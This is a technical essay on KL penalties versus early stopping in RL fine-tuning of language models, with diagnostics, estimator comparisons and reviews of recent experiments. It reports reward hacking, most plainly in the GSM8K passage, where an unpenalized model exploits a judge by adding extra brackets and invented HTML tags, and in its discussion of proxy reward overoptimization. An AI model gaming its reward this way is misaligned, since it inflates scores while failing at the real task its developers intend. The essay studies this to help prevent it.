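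The logged KL distance may also be wrong. The average log-ratio of sampled responses is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative. A popular alternative by John Schulman adds π₀(y)/π(y) − 1 to each log-ratio, which makes every term nonnegative. Its variance can be unbounded, however, because π₀(y)/π(y) is enormous when the tuned model writes a response that training has made very unlikely. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compared these estimators on a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews, where the KL distance was 6.76. With one response per prompt, the plain average had a standard deviation of 0.16, while Schulman's version averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The paper recommends computing the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at every position, which reduced the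 standard deviation to 0.11.

Some training code uses half the squared log-ratio instead. Zhang and Ba show that this has the right gradient but the wrong value. In the running example, it would give 1.34 instead of 1.06 after 20 updates, and the implied β between updates 10 and 20 would be 0.53 instead of 0.68. If the log records average KL per token, one must also convert it to KL per response, or a change in response length will look like a change in slope.

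### Log-ratios against rewards

The next test uses a fixed set of responses to each prompt, with their training rewards and their log-probabilities under the reference policy and the checkpoint. On the tilting path, the log-ratio of a response's checkpoint probability to its reference probability is λr(y) minus a constant for the prompt. Plotting log-ratio against reward therefore gives a straight line for each prompt, and every line has slope λ. The log-ratio of a given response has no sampling error, so a few responses per prompt can reveal a clear departure from the path.

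At a KL distance of 0.297, the log-ratios in the running example are:

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient, 10 updates | −0.77 | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| Ordinary gradient, about 39 updates | −0.95 | 0.52 | 0.96 |

With the natural gradient, the log-ratios rise by 1 at each step in reward. With the ordinary gradient, they rise by 1.47 from A to B but only 0.44 from B to C.

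The scatter around the line also gives an estimate of the KL distance from the policy to the β-optimum. If the deviations from a line of slope 1/β are small, this distance is about half their variance under the current policy. For the ordinary gradient with β = 1, half the variance is 0.034, which matches the exact KL distance.

The pattern of deviations points to the cause:

- If responses that were likelier at the start gained more than others with the same reward, the ordinary gradient's weighting by probability is the natural suspect.
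- Straight lines with different slopes mean that the prompts have separate clocks.
- If deviations follow some shared feature of the responses, such as their length, the policy class may be unable to separate that feature from the reward.
- Deviations that change from one random seed to the next come from sampling.

Pass-or-fail rewards have only two values, so a line always fits the two average log-ratios. The test is then whether the log-ratio is constant among the right answers to a prompt, and constant among the wrong ones.

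The closest published measurement is by Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. After each update, they take the sampled responses with the highest and lowest advantage for each prompt and measure how much the log-odds between them have risen. Dividing the advantage gap by this rise gives an implied KL coefficient for that update. Two responses per prompt are too few to test whether the log-odds rise linearly with the advantage gap, and averaging over prompts hides differences in slope between prompts. They measure each change from the previous policy, so getting λ would require following the same responses through the whole run. They also don't compare the trained policy with the tilted optimum.

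Their calculations show how much GRPO's division by the standard deviation could make the slopes differ between prompts. With eight responses per group, an idealized update tilts the policy about one and a half times as much on a prompt with one right answer as on a prompt with four.

They also point out that with β = 0.001 and a reward gap of 1, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰. Going from a 10% to a 99.9% success rate on the tilting path multiplies those odds by only about e⁹. With a coefficient this small, the end of training would limit the tilt long before the penalty did.

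### Two checkpoints, without rewards

If the rewards are no longer available, one can still compare log-ratios at two checkpoints. For any two responses to the same prompt, the difference between their log-ratios is λ times their difference in reward. Between the two checkpoints, all these differences should grow by the same factor, the ratio of the later tilt strength to the earlier one. In the running example, every difference doubles between updates 10 and 20.

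The test should compare differences between log-probabilities, because a single log-probability is not linear in λ. Each contains the term −log Z(λ), whose second derivative is minus the reward variance. B's log-probability rises until about update 9 and then falls, so a straight line explains only 12% of its variation over the first 20 updates. For A and C, which change much more, a line explains 98% and 97%.

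If a run fails the test, the direction of training has changed. With the ordinary gradient, B's and C's log-ratios at first exceed A's by exactly the same amount. After 39 updates, C's lead over A is 1.3 times B's, whereas on the tilting path it is always twice B's. Changing rewards, a changing fit to limited features, or sampling noise can also change the direction.

A run can pass this test and still be on the wrong path. For example, exact natural gradient on a log-sigmoid of the reward moves in a fixed direction, so all differences grow in proportion. But a plot of the log-ratios against the original reward would be curved.

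### The best reward at the same KL distance

The most direct test compares the run's reward with the highest reward that any policy can have at the same KL distance. For a run at distance K, this ceiling is

the minimum over β of β log Z(1/β) + βK.

The first term is the value of J_β at its optimum. We can again estimate it by averaging exp(r/β) over reference samples, as *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) notes. For the ordinary gradient run in the example, the minimum is at β = 1, where the ceiling is 0.767 + 0.297 = 1.064. The run's reward is 1.030, so the gap is again 0.034. The two gaps match because of the earlier identity for a policy's shortfall on J_β, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also states.

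The estimate becomes unreliable at large λ. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* cites a result that choosing one of n reference samples with probability proportional to exp(λr) approximates the tilted policy with a KL error of order 1/n. But the number of samples needed also depends on λ. By the usual formula, the n reweighted samples are equivalent to n Z(λ)²/Z(2λ) independent draws from the tilted policy. In the running example, this is 56% of n at λ = 1 and 22% at λ = 2, and it approaches 10%, the reference probability of C, as λ grows. If the best responses have a reference probability of one in a million, a thousand samples will almost certainly miss them all.

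These errors make the run look better than it is. The logarithm of a sample average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average, so the estimated ceiling tends to be too low and the measured gap too small. If a run scores clearly above its estimated ceiling, the estimate is wrong, because no policy can exceed the true ceiling.

Pass-or-fail rewards make the test much easier. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p₀, the smallest KL distance at which a policy can solve it with probability p is

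p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

Raising the success rate from 10% to 50% takes a KL distance of at least 0.51, and reaching 100% takes at least 2.30. If the run's measured distance for that prompt is larger, the excess is the trained policy's KL distance to the tilted policy with the same success rate. The main source of error is the estimate of p₀. If the true value is 10%, an estimate from 100 samples could easily be 7% or 13%, which would change the minimum distance for reaching 50% from 0.51 to 0.67 or 0.40.

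With many prompts, it helps to compute the gap twice, once with a separate λ for each prompt and once with a single shared λ. The first gap measures how far the run has moved from the individual tilting paths. The second also includes the loss from distributing the KL distance poorly across prompts.

This test can detect a failure that isn't visible in a rising reward curve. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a softmax bandit in which the reference policy gives the best response a probability of at least one in six. Training with the exact ordinary gradient then drives that probability almost to zero while the expected reward keeps rising. A KL penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy doesn't prevent this, because it pulls back strongly only after the probability has collapsed. Samples from the reference policy would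 contain the best response about one time in six, so the ceiling would be far above the run's reward. The best response never loses probability on the exact path, so tracking the log-probabilities of the best reference samples during training is also useful.

Comparing several runs can reveal some failures without an estimate of the highest attainable reward. If two runs have the same KL distance and one has a lower reward, that run is off the path, since the tilted policy at that distance does at least as well as the better run. Amini and colleagues trained 18 film-review models with each of two KL gradient estimators, using coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% came from the less noisy estimator. Noise in the penalty alone therefore seems to leave many runs below the attainable reward. Comparing runs with each other can't show how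 far the best ones are from the optimum.

Khalaf and colleagues compute a gap to the tilted optimum at equal reward for a method that samples from the reference policy a random number of times and keeps the best response. They find a nearly optimal tradeoff. This result isn't evidence about trained models, because training has to change the policy through shared weights. Ackermann and colleagues did study trained models, and found a mismatch between runs with and without reference resets, which is indirect evidence that training doesn't follow the path.

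### Nearly linear training runs

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a large study of training dynamics, bears most directly on the two-checkpoint test. It examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. It compares 13 settings: 12 reinforcement learning runs and one run of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. The reinforcement learning runs used models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three algorithms: GRPO; REINFORCE++, which normalizes advantages across the batch; and GSPO, which applies its updates to whole responses. None of these runs had a KL penalty.

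Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the value of each weight that changed, as a function of the training step. They did the same for the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of solutions, which the initial model had written to problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

| | Median R², weights | Median R², tokens | Weights above 0.7 | Tokens above 0.7 |
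|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 reinforcement learning runs | 0.73–0.87 | 0.73–0.84 | 70–82% | 61–74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.34 | 26% | 21% |

The pattern persisted when they replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, raised the learning rate tenfold, or started from a model without prior fine-tuning. Tokens whose log-probabilities changed most, such as "wait" and "but", tended to have the straightest trajectories. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less controlled because that run used a different model, a different dataset, and a learning rate a thousand times that of most other runs.

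An R² of 0.7 is also a weak standard for a straight line. A quantity that grows as the square of time has an R² of 0.94, and a random walk with no drift averages about 0.44. The reinforcement learning runs clearly drift, but the supervised run's median of 0.43 is about what random movement alone would give.

Wang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the drift. They assume "lazy" training, in which the weights move so little that the gradient of each response's log-probability barely changes. The GRPO gradient then stays close to

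√(p/(1 − p)) × v,

where p is the average success rate and v is the average gradient of the log-probabilities of correct responses under the initial model. The direction v is fixed, and the factor in front stays between 0.5 and 2 while p is between 20% and 80%. The error bound grows with the distance from the initial weights, so the guarantee weakens as training goes on.

They attribute the linearity largely to noise. When a single reward for the final answer covers thousands of tokens, rare patterns get inconsistent signals that cancel out, while common successful patterns accumulate. To test this, they randomly flipped the sign of the loss in supervised fine-tuning. Flipping it separately for each token raised the median R² of the weights from 0.43 to 0.58, and flipping it for whole sequences raised it to 0.57. Adding more noise eventually lowered R². Noise therefore contributes, but adding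 it closed less than half of the gap in R² between supervised fine-tuning and most of the reinforcement learning runs.

Following the tilting path requires a fixed direction, but not every fixed direction works, and the theorem's direction v generally doesn't. Suppose B and C in the running example are both correct. Then v lowers A's logit by 0.60 and raises B's by 0.45 and C's by 0.15, whereas tilting would raise B's and C's equally. In the bandit, v is the direction of the ordinary gradient at the start of training. In a language model, a small movement along v changes a response's log-probability according to how similar its gradient is to those of typical correct responses. To match tilting, this similarity would have to be the same for all correct responses to a prompt and the same for all incorrect ones.

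Wang and colleagues fit their lines against training steps, not reward, so their results don't settle this question. In the running example, R² against training steps can't distinguish the two gradients. Up to a KL distance of about 0.3, both gradients give an R² of about 0.99 or higher for A and C and about 0.9 for B, and only the slopes differ.

Token log-probabilities and the differences between them also aren't expected to be linear in λ. Only differences between the log-probabilities of complete responses are. In the earlier tree, where L leads to a reward of 1 or 0 and R always to 0.5, the log-odds of L over R on the exact path are 0.12 at λ = 1 and 0.43 at λ = 2. They more than triple because the expected reward after L rises as the policy learns to make the good choice there.

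### Extrapolating from early checkpoints

If a run moves in a straight line, early checkpoints should predict later ones. If a softmax bandit follows the path exactly, doubling every log-ratio at update 10 and renormalizing gives the policy at update 20. Wang and colleagues extrapolate a language model's weights or next-token logits from two checkpoints.

The model with extrapolated logits averaged 0.467 across three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, 4.2% higher than the standard trained model's 0.448. Extrapolating weights, by alternating 20 steps of real training with 100 extrapolated steps, reached 38% accuracy on the 2024 AIME after 180 training steps instead of 1,100, a speedup of 6.1 times. For a target of 40%, a more cautious schedule was 1.6 times as fast as standard training.

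These gains show that the early direction is useful, but they don't show that the trained policy followed it. An exact extrapolation would reproduce the later checkpoint, including its score. Wang and colleagues think the logit method does better because it avoids damage from late in training, which would mean the real run departed from the extrapolated line. They also report that the weights stop moving linearly when the model's outputs lose their variety.

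Later work disagrees on how straight the line is. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, fitted lines to the main component of each weight matrix's change over ten checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. More than half the predictions had a negative R², meaning they were less accurate than always predicting the average of the true values. Prediction is a harder test than fitting a line to a completed run, so both results can be right.

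Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, tested extrapolation from the first 15–20% of training on three Qwen models. They found that the full path through weight space is curved, but that movement along its main direction in each weight matrix is close to linear, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems:

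| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2% | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Full training | 71.5% | 85.5% | 88.5% |
| Extrapolated logits | 64.9% | 79.2% | 81.8% |
| Extrapolated weights | 70.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Extrapolated main direction | 71.6% | 85.6% | 87.4% |

Of the three methods, the logit method comes closest to moving along the tilting path, and it did worst on all three models, well below full training. Even matching accuracy would be weak evidence, since very different policies can solve the same share of problems.

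Extrapolating further gives stronger evidence. On the exact path, more tilt always raises the expected reward, up to the best that the reference policy can produce. When Wei and colleagues extrapolated Qwen3-8B from its first 50 steps to step 1,000, its accuracy fell to 22.7%, below the 73.9% it had before training. Extrapolating from the first 125 steps instead gave 85.6% at step 1,000, but for Qwen3-4B the longer window made the collapse worse. Moving further in a fixed direction in weight space therefore isn't the same as increasing the tilt strength, even when that direction predicts the next few hundred steps well.

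## Stopping early or adding a KL penalty: what experiments show

The claim that a KL penalty acts like early stopping comes from one experiment in the 2022 paper on reward model overoptimization. Human ratings of every checkpoint would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. For the penalty experiment, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a proxy of the same size and varied the KL coefficient.

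When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the KL distance, all the runs fell on the same curve. A penalty made the gold score settle earlier but didn't move the curve, so they called its effect "akin to early stopping". The KL distance grew roughly quadratically without a penalty but levelled off with the larger penalties. But at the same KL distance, the penalized runs scored higher on the proxy. Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

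### Equal gold scores, different policies

Most of this fits the tilting path. Runs on the path with the same KL distance have the same policy, so their gold scores must fall on one curve. The levelling off fits too, since a penalized run approaches λ = 1/β. The quadratic growth is weaker evidence, because it isn't specific to the path.

At equal KL, the unpenalized runs had lower proxy scores than the penalized runs. If both had been on the path of KL-regularized optima, their scores would have been equal, so the unpenalized runs must have been off it.

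Another result in the same paper supports this. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a KL distance of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand responses. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. The tilting path gives the highest possible proxy reward at any given KL distance, so much of PPO's KL must have come from changes that added little reward.

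In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that the runs had apparently learned different policies that received equal gold scores. The reader expected the equivalence to break down for a large proxy trained on plenty of data, because such a proxy would nearly agree with the gold model, and a higher proxy score at the same KL should then mean a higher gold score. One author wasn't sure of the cause, but guessed that it was the many extra steps that penalized runs take to reach a given KL distance, which perhaps let the policy exploit the proxy's errors further. Another reader asked how far apart a stopped model and a penalized model were in KL. The author didn't have that measurement, and said that the claim rested on the overlap of the plotted curves. The author added that the effect had appeared in other environments, but not with some other hyperparameters.

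With exact natural gradient, the extra steps would only make the policy follow the same path more slowly, but with ordinary gradients they can change the result. The penalty keeps reversing changes that increase KL without increasing reward, which brings the policy closer to the tilting path and raises its proxy score. In the running example, at a KL distance of 0.297, the converged penalized run likewise has a slightly higher proxy reward than an ordinary-gradient run stopped at the same distance.

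The theory doesn't predict equal gold scores for these two policies. If the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0.2, the penalized policy has a true reward of 0.447 and the stopped one has 0.558. Other true rewards could reverse the order. The shared gold curve therefore seems specific to those models and settings.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts that a KL penalty adds little true reward compared with stopping at a KL threshold, but notes that the penalized run's higher proxy score implies a different policy, which may generalize differently. The paper also discusses interpreting RLHF as Bayesian inference, with the initial model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This interpretation fits a converged penalized run because its optimum is a tilted reference policy. It fits a stopped run only if that run's policy is also on the tilting path, which equal gold scores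 can't establish.

The "unpenalized" runs also had some KL control. Gao and colleagues note that PPO implicitly penalizes distance from a recent policy, which slows the growth of KL from the initial policy. They couldn't explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. In the exact theory, limiting each step changes only how fast the policy moves along the path, so the difference in overoptimization is another sign that the runs were off the path.

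### Newer comparisons at equal KL

Later experiments show that the gold score can depend on more than the KL distance. In 2026, Ackermann and colleagues used a similar design for Reddit summarization, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with a range of fixed KL coefficients, and also with reference resets. At a given KL distance, the runs with resets had higher gold scores than those with any fixed coefficient.

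Even matching both KL and proxy reward isn't enough. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with several methods, none of which used an explicit KL penalty. Two of the methods correct the reward for possible errors in the proxy. One guards against a low reward in the worst case, and the other against falling far short of the best policy. These are their results at the peak of the gold score, averaged over five seeds, together with those of plain PPO and GRPO:

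| Method | KL distance | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 27.2 | 2.35 | 1.20 |
| GRPO | 38.8 | 2.80 | 1.27 |
| Worst-case reward | 33.3 | 2.55 | 0.79 |
| Worst-case regret | 32.5 | 2.53 | 1.43 |

The two corrected methods have nearly the same KL and proxy reward, but one has almost twice the gold reward of the other. Their policies should differ, since they train on different corrected rewards, but a developer who looked only at KL and proxy reward might conclude that the policies were the same.

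In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) varied the KL coefficient for PPO and for a method that learns the value of each token under the penalty. The two methods gave similar curves of final reward against final KL, but a language model judge preferred the new method's responses at every coefficient tested, on both summarization and dialogue. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, and the training runs were noisy, so the size of the preference is uncertain.

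None of these three papers compares an early-stopped run with a KL-penalized run that has converged at the same KL distance. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots 752 gold scores against KL, but the KL values come from saved analysis files whose processing can't be fully reconstructed, and the paper warns against treating them as a validated KL budget.

### Choosing the best checkpoint with and without a penalty

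A more practical comparison lets each method keep its best checkpoint, whatever the KL distance. Ackermann and colleagues did this on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. They stopped each run according to its win rate during training. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer:

| Qwen2.5 model | Before RL | Stopped, no penalty | Stopped, with penalty |
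|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

If training followed the tilting path, the unpenalized run would pass through the same policies as the penalized one, so a well-chosen checkpoint would score equally well. But the penalty helped at all three model sizes, and stopping alone did not improve the smallest model over its starting point. This is the best evidence here that a penalty can have effects that early stopping doesn't reproduce.

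The comparison favors the penalty somewhat, because Ackermann and colleagues searched over as many as five coefficients for each model size. The reward model also mattered a lot. When they repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5B model, including the reward model, the penalized win rates were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. That range is wider than any difference between stopping with and without a penalty.

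On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the value of the penalty depended on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues compared a rule-based reward with scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer. Both versions also rewarded correct formatting. These are the test accuracies after training:

| Reward | Model | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% |
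| Rule-based | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty hurt the smaller model and hardly affected the larger one. The penalty coefficient had not been tuned for this task, so a lower coefficient might have done less harm. When the reward came from the judge, the larger model trained without the penalty ended up almost useless. The unpenalized 0.5B model learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

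These figures come from the end of training, not the best checkpoint. In the 0.5B run with the judge, true accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's scores rose sharply. A developer who checked even a small set of answers with a rule-based grader could have kept a much better model. The result shows the danger of training with neither a KL penalty nor a reliable signal for when to stop.

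One stopping time may also not suit every prompt. In an unpenalized run on the MATH dataset, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Over the same steps, accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 83.0% to 87.0% and then to 87.9%. The best time to stop for easy questions was therefore too late for hard ones. Exact natural gradient with a separate set of logits for each prompt would never lower the success rate on any prompt, so the decline on hard questions comes from shared weights, sampling or some other departure from the theory.

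### Reasoning models without a penalty

Developers of reasoning models have been the most willing to drop the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1, which made GRPO popular, still had one. In 2025, several open projects, including DAPO (a modified version of GRPO) and DeepCoder (a coding model), argued for removing it because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning. Ackermann and colleagues note that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were also trained without a penalty, but Kimi K2 kept one.

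These recipes show that good models don't require a KL penalty, but they don't isolate the penalty's effect. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) tested removing it on Qwen3-1.7B with three versions of GRPO and found relatively small differences in performance.

The exact theory predicts that a KL penalty makes little difference when its coefficient is small and the run is short. With β = 0.001, a run that would have reached λ = 9 without a penalty still reaches 8.96. Finding no difference in such a run is therefore weak evidence of what a penalty would do in a much longer one.

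The penalty may also be worth keeping when the reward is only pass or fail. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that expected reward alone can't distinguish between different mixtures of correct answers, whereas a KL penalty favors the reference model's own mixture. Exact natural gradient would preserve that mixture without a penalty, but ordinary gradients and sampling noise don't, so in practice the penalty has something to correct.

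### A very small penalty in a very long run

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) kept the KL penalty for a long training effort of about 16,000 GPU hours. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to write out its reasoning, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They think the arguments against a penalty often apply to base models, which need to change a lot before they can reason at length, whereas their starting model already could.

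They used a KL coefficient of only 0.0001 and split the training into eight successive runs. When they extended the first run, the model's score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. So they made the current policy the new reference, cleared the optimizer's running averages and continued with the same settings, and validation scores rose again. They repeated these resets when progress stalled or scores fell. By the end, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 13.9 on coding.

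This shows that a model can keep improving over a long run when trained with a penalty and resets. The new reference may not have caused the recovery, since every reset also cleared the optimizer state, and some came with new data or other changes. The resets also weaken the penalty's limit on how far the model moves from the original.

In a separate test, GRPO's output entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, fell sharply early in training without the penalty. Adding the penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 reduced this drop. DAPO's looser limit on increases in token probability also helped, and the final recipe used both.

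The visible effect of such a small coefficient is surprising, since no real run gets anywhere near the optimum of J_β at β = 0.0001.

Part of the answer may be how the code computes the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* puts Schulman's estimate of the KL distance directly into the loss. For a response sampled from the current policy, the gradient of this estimate is

(1 − π₀(y)/π(y)) ∇log π(y).

Averaging over the current policy cancels π(y) in the second term and leaves −Σ π₀(y) ∇log π(y). This is the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), the distance in the opposite direction from the one in J_β. In a bandit, the corresponding optimum is

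π(y) = β π₀(y) / (μ − r(y)),

where the constant μ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. This isn't an exponential tilt. If a response's reward is 1 below the best, its probability at a small β is about β times its reference value. For β = 0.0001 that is one ten-thousandth, whereas the tilted policy would reduce it by a factor of about e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The penalty therefore protects unlikely responses far more than the same coefficient does in J_β. Whether this explains the entropy result is uncertain, since a language model applies the penalty token by token and shares its weights across responses.

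### Resets and a shrinking coefficient

Ackermann and colleagues also tested whether resets offer anything beyond a weaker penalty. On the summarization task, they compared GRPO with a tuned, fixed coefficient to GRPO with resets, usually every 200 steps. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summary:

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
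| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped a lot on three of the four models. To test whether resets help only because they weaken the penalty, Ackermann and colleagues trained the 1B Pythia model with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i in round i. Under the exact theory, this schedule gives the same optimum as resetting after every round. It did better than a constant coefficient but didn't match the resets.

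A weaker penalty therefore explains at most part of the benefit. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the rest to how the runs move through weight space. They found that the gradient shrank late in each round, after the reward had levelled off, and that the reward model was more accurate on the policy's responses at that stage. A reset then keeps the next round near the weights reached at that stage, while a shrinking penalty toward the original model doesn't. In line with this, rounds with more steps generally gave a better tradeoff between gold reward and KL.

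The form of the penalty could also contribute. Ackermann and colleagues put their KL estimate in the loss too, and if its gradient is that of KL(π₀‖π), the tilts from successive rounds no longer add. In the running example, two rounds at β = 1 with a reset between them would give C a probability of 0.746, while one round at β = 0.5 would give it 0.715. With the gradient of J_β, both would give 0.660. This can't account for the whole result, but it means the two training schedules may have had different optima from the start.

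The experiment also casts doubt on the equivalence between penalties and stopping, even though it doesn't compare them, because both predictions assume the same rule for adding tilts.

### Choosing between them

Early stopping is attractive mainly because developers can choose the strength of regularization after seeing the results. One unpenalized run with saved checkpoints covers the whole range of KL coefficients, at least approximately. A penalized run takes about three times as many updates to get within 5% of its optimum as an unpenalized run takes to reach the same tilt strength. For the 1.5B model on AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.1 and 0.15. Under the exact theory, running all five that close to convergence would take about 7.6 times as many updates as one unpenalized run that passes all five optima.

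Stopping works only if something shows when to stop. The best signal is a trusted evaluation, either of successive checkpoints or of the covariance between true and proxy reward. A KL threshold from an earlier run is a cheaper alternative. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward in their reinforcement learning runs with the curve

gold reward = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL.

This peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so estimating a and b gives a KL distance at which to stop. They also found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL distance, although the larger policy moved more slowly. For a given reward model, a KL threshold may therefore transfer between policy sizes better than a step count. It doesn't transfer well between algorithms, since the peaks were at 27 for PPO and 39 for GRPO.

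The case for stopping early without a KL penalty is strongest when a program checks the answers and a reliable held-out test is available. The proxy reward is then less likely to be badly wrong, and the GSM8K runs with rule-based rewards suggest that a penalty can reduce accuracy.

A penalty is safer than early stopping when developers can't evaluate often or don't trust their evaluations. In the running example with an overrated C, an unpenalized run that continues past the peak loses true reward, while a run with β = 0.84 settles at the peak of 0.451. The coefficient doesn't have to be very accurate, since the true reward settles at 0.400 with β = 0.5 and at 0.402 with β = 2. The penalty also reduces errors from earlier in the run, which probably explains some of its advantage on AlpacaFarm.

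With a KL penalty, developers must choose the coefficient in advance, and the effect of a given value depends on the reward's scale and the details of the code. They must also run the reference model on every training batch, whereas early stopping needs it only when they measure the KL distance.

For a learned reward model or a language model judge, combining early stopping with a KL penalty is often the better choice. One option is to set β to about half the value that seems right and then select a checkpoint. Under exact natural gradient, the run reaches the intended tilt strength after about 39% more updates than it would without a penalty. By then, the penalty has halved the effect of errors from the first updates. If developers train past this point, the tilt strength can at most double, whereas without a penalty it would keep growing. They can still stop earlier if evaluations get worse,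 or continue if the coefficient they originally intended was too high.
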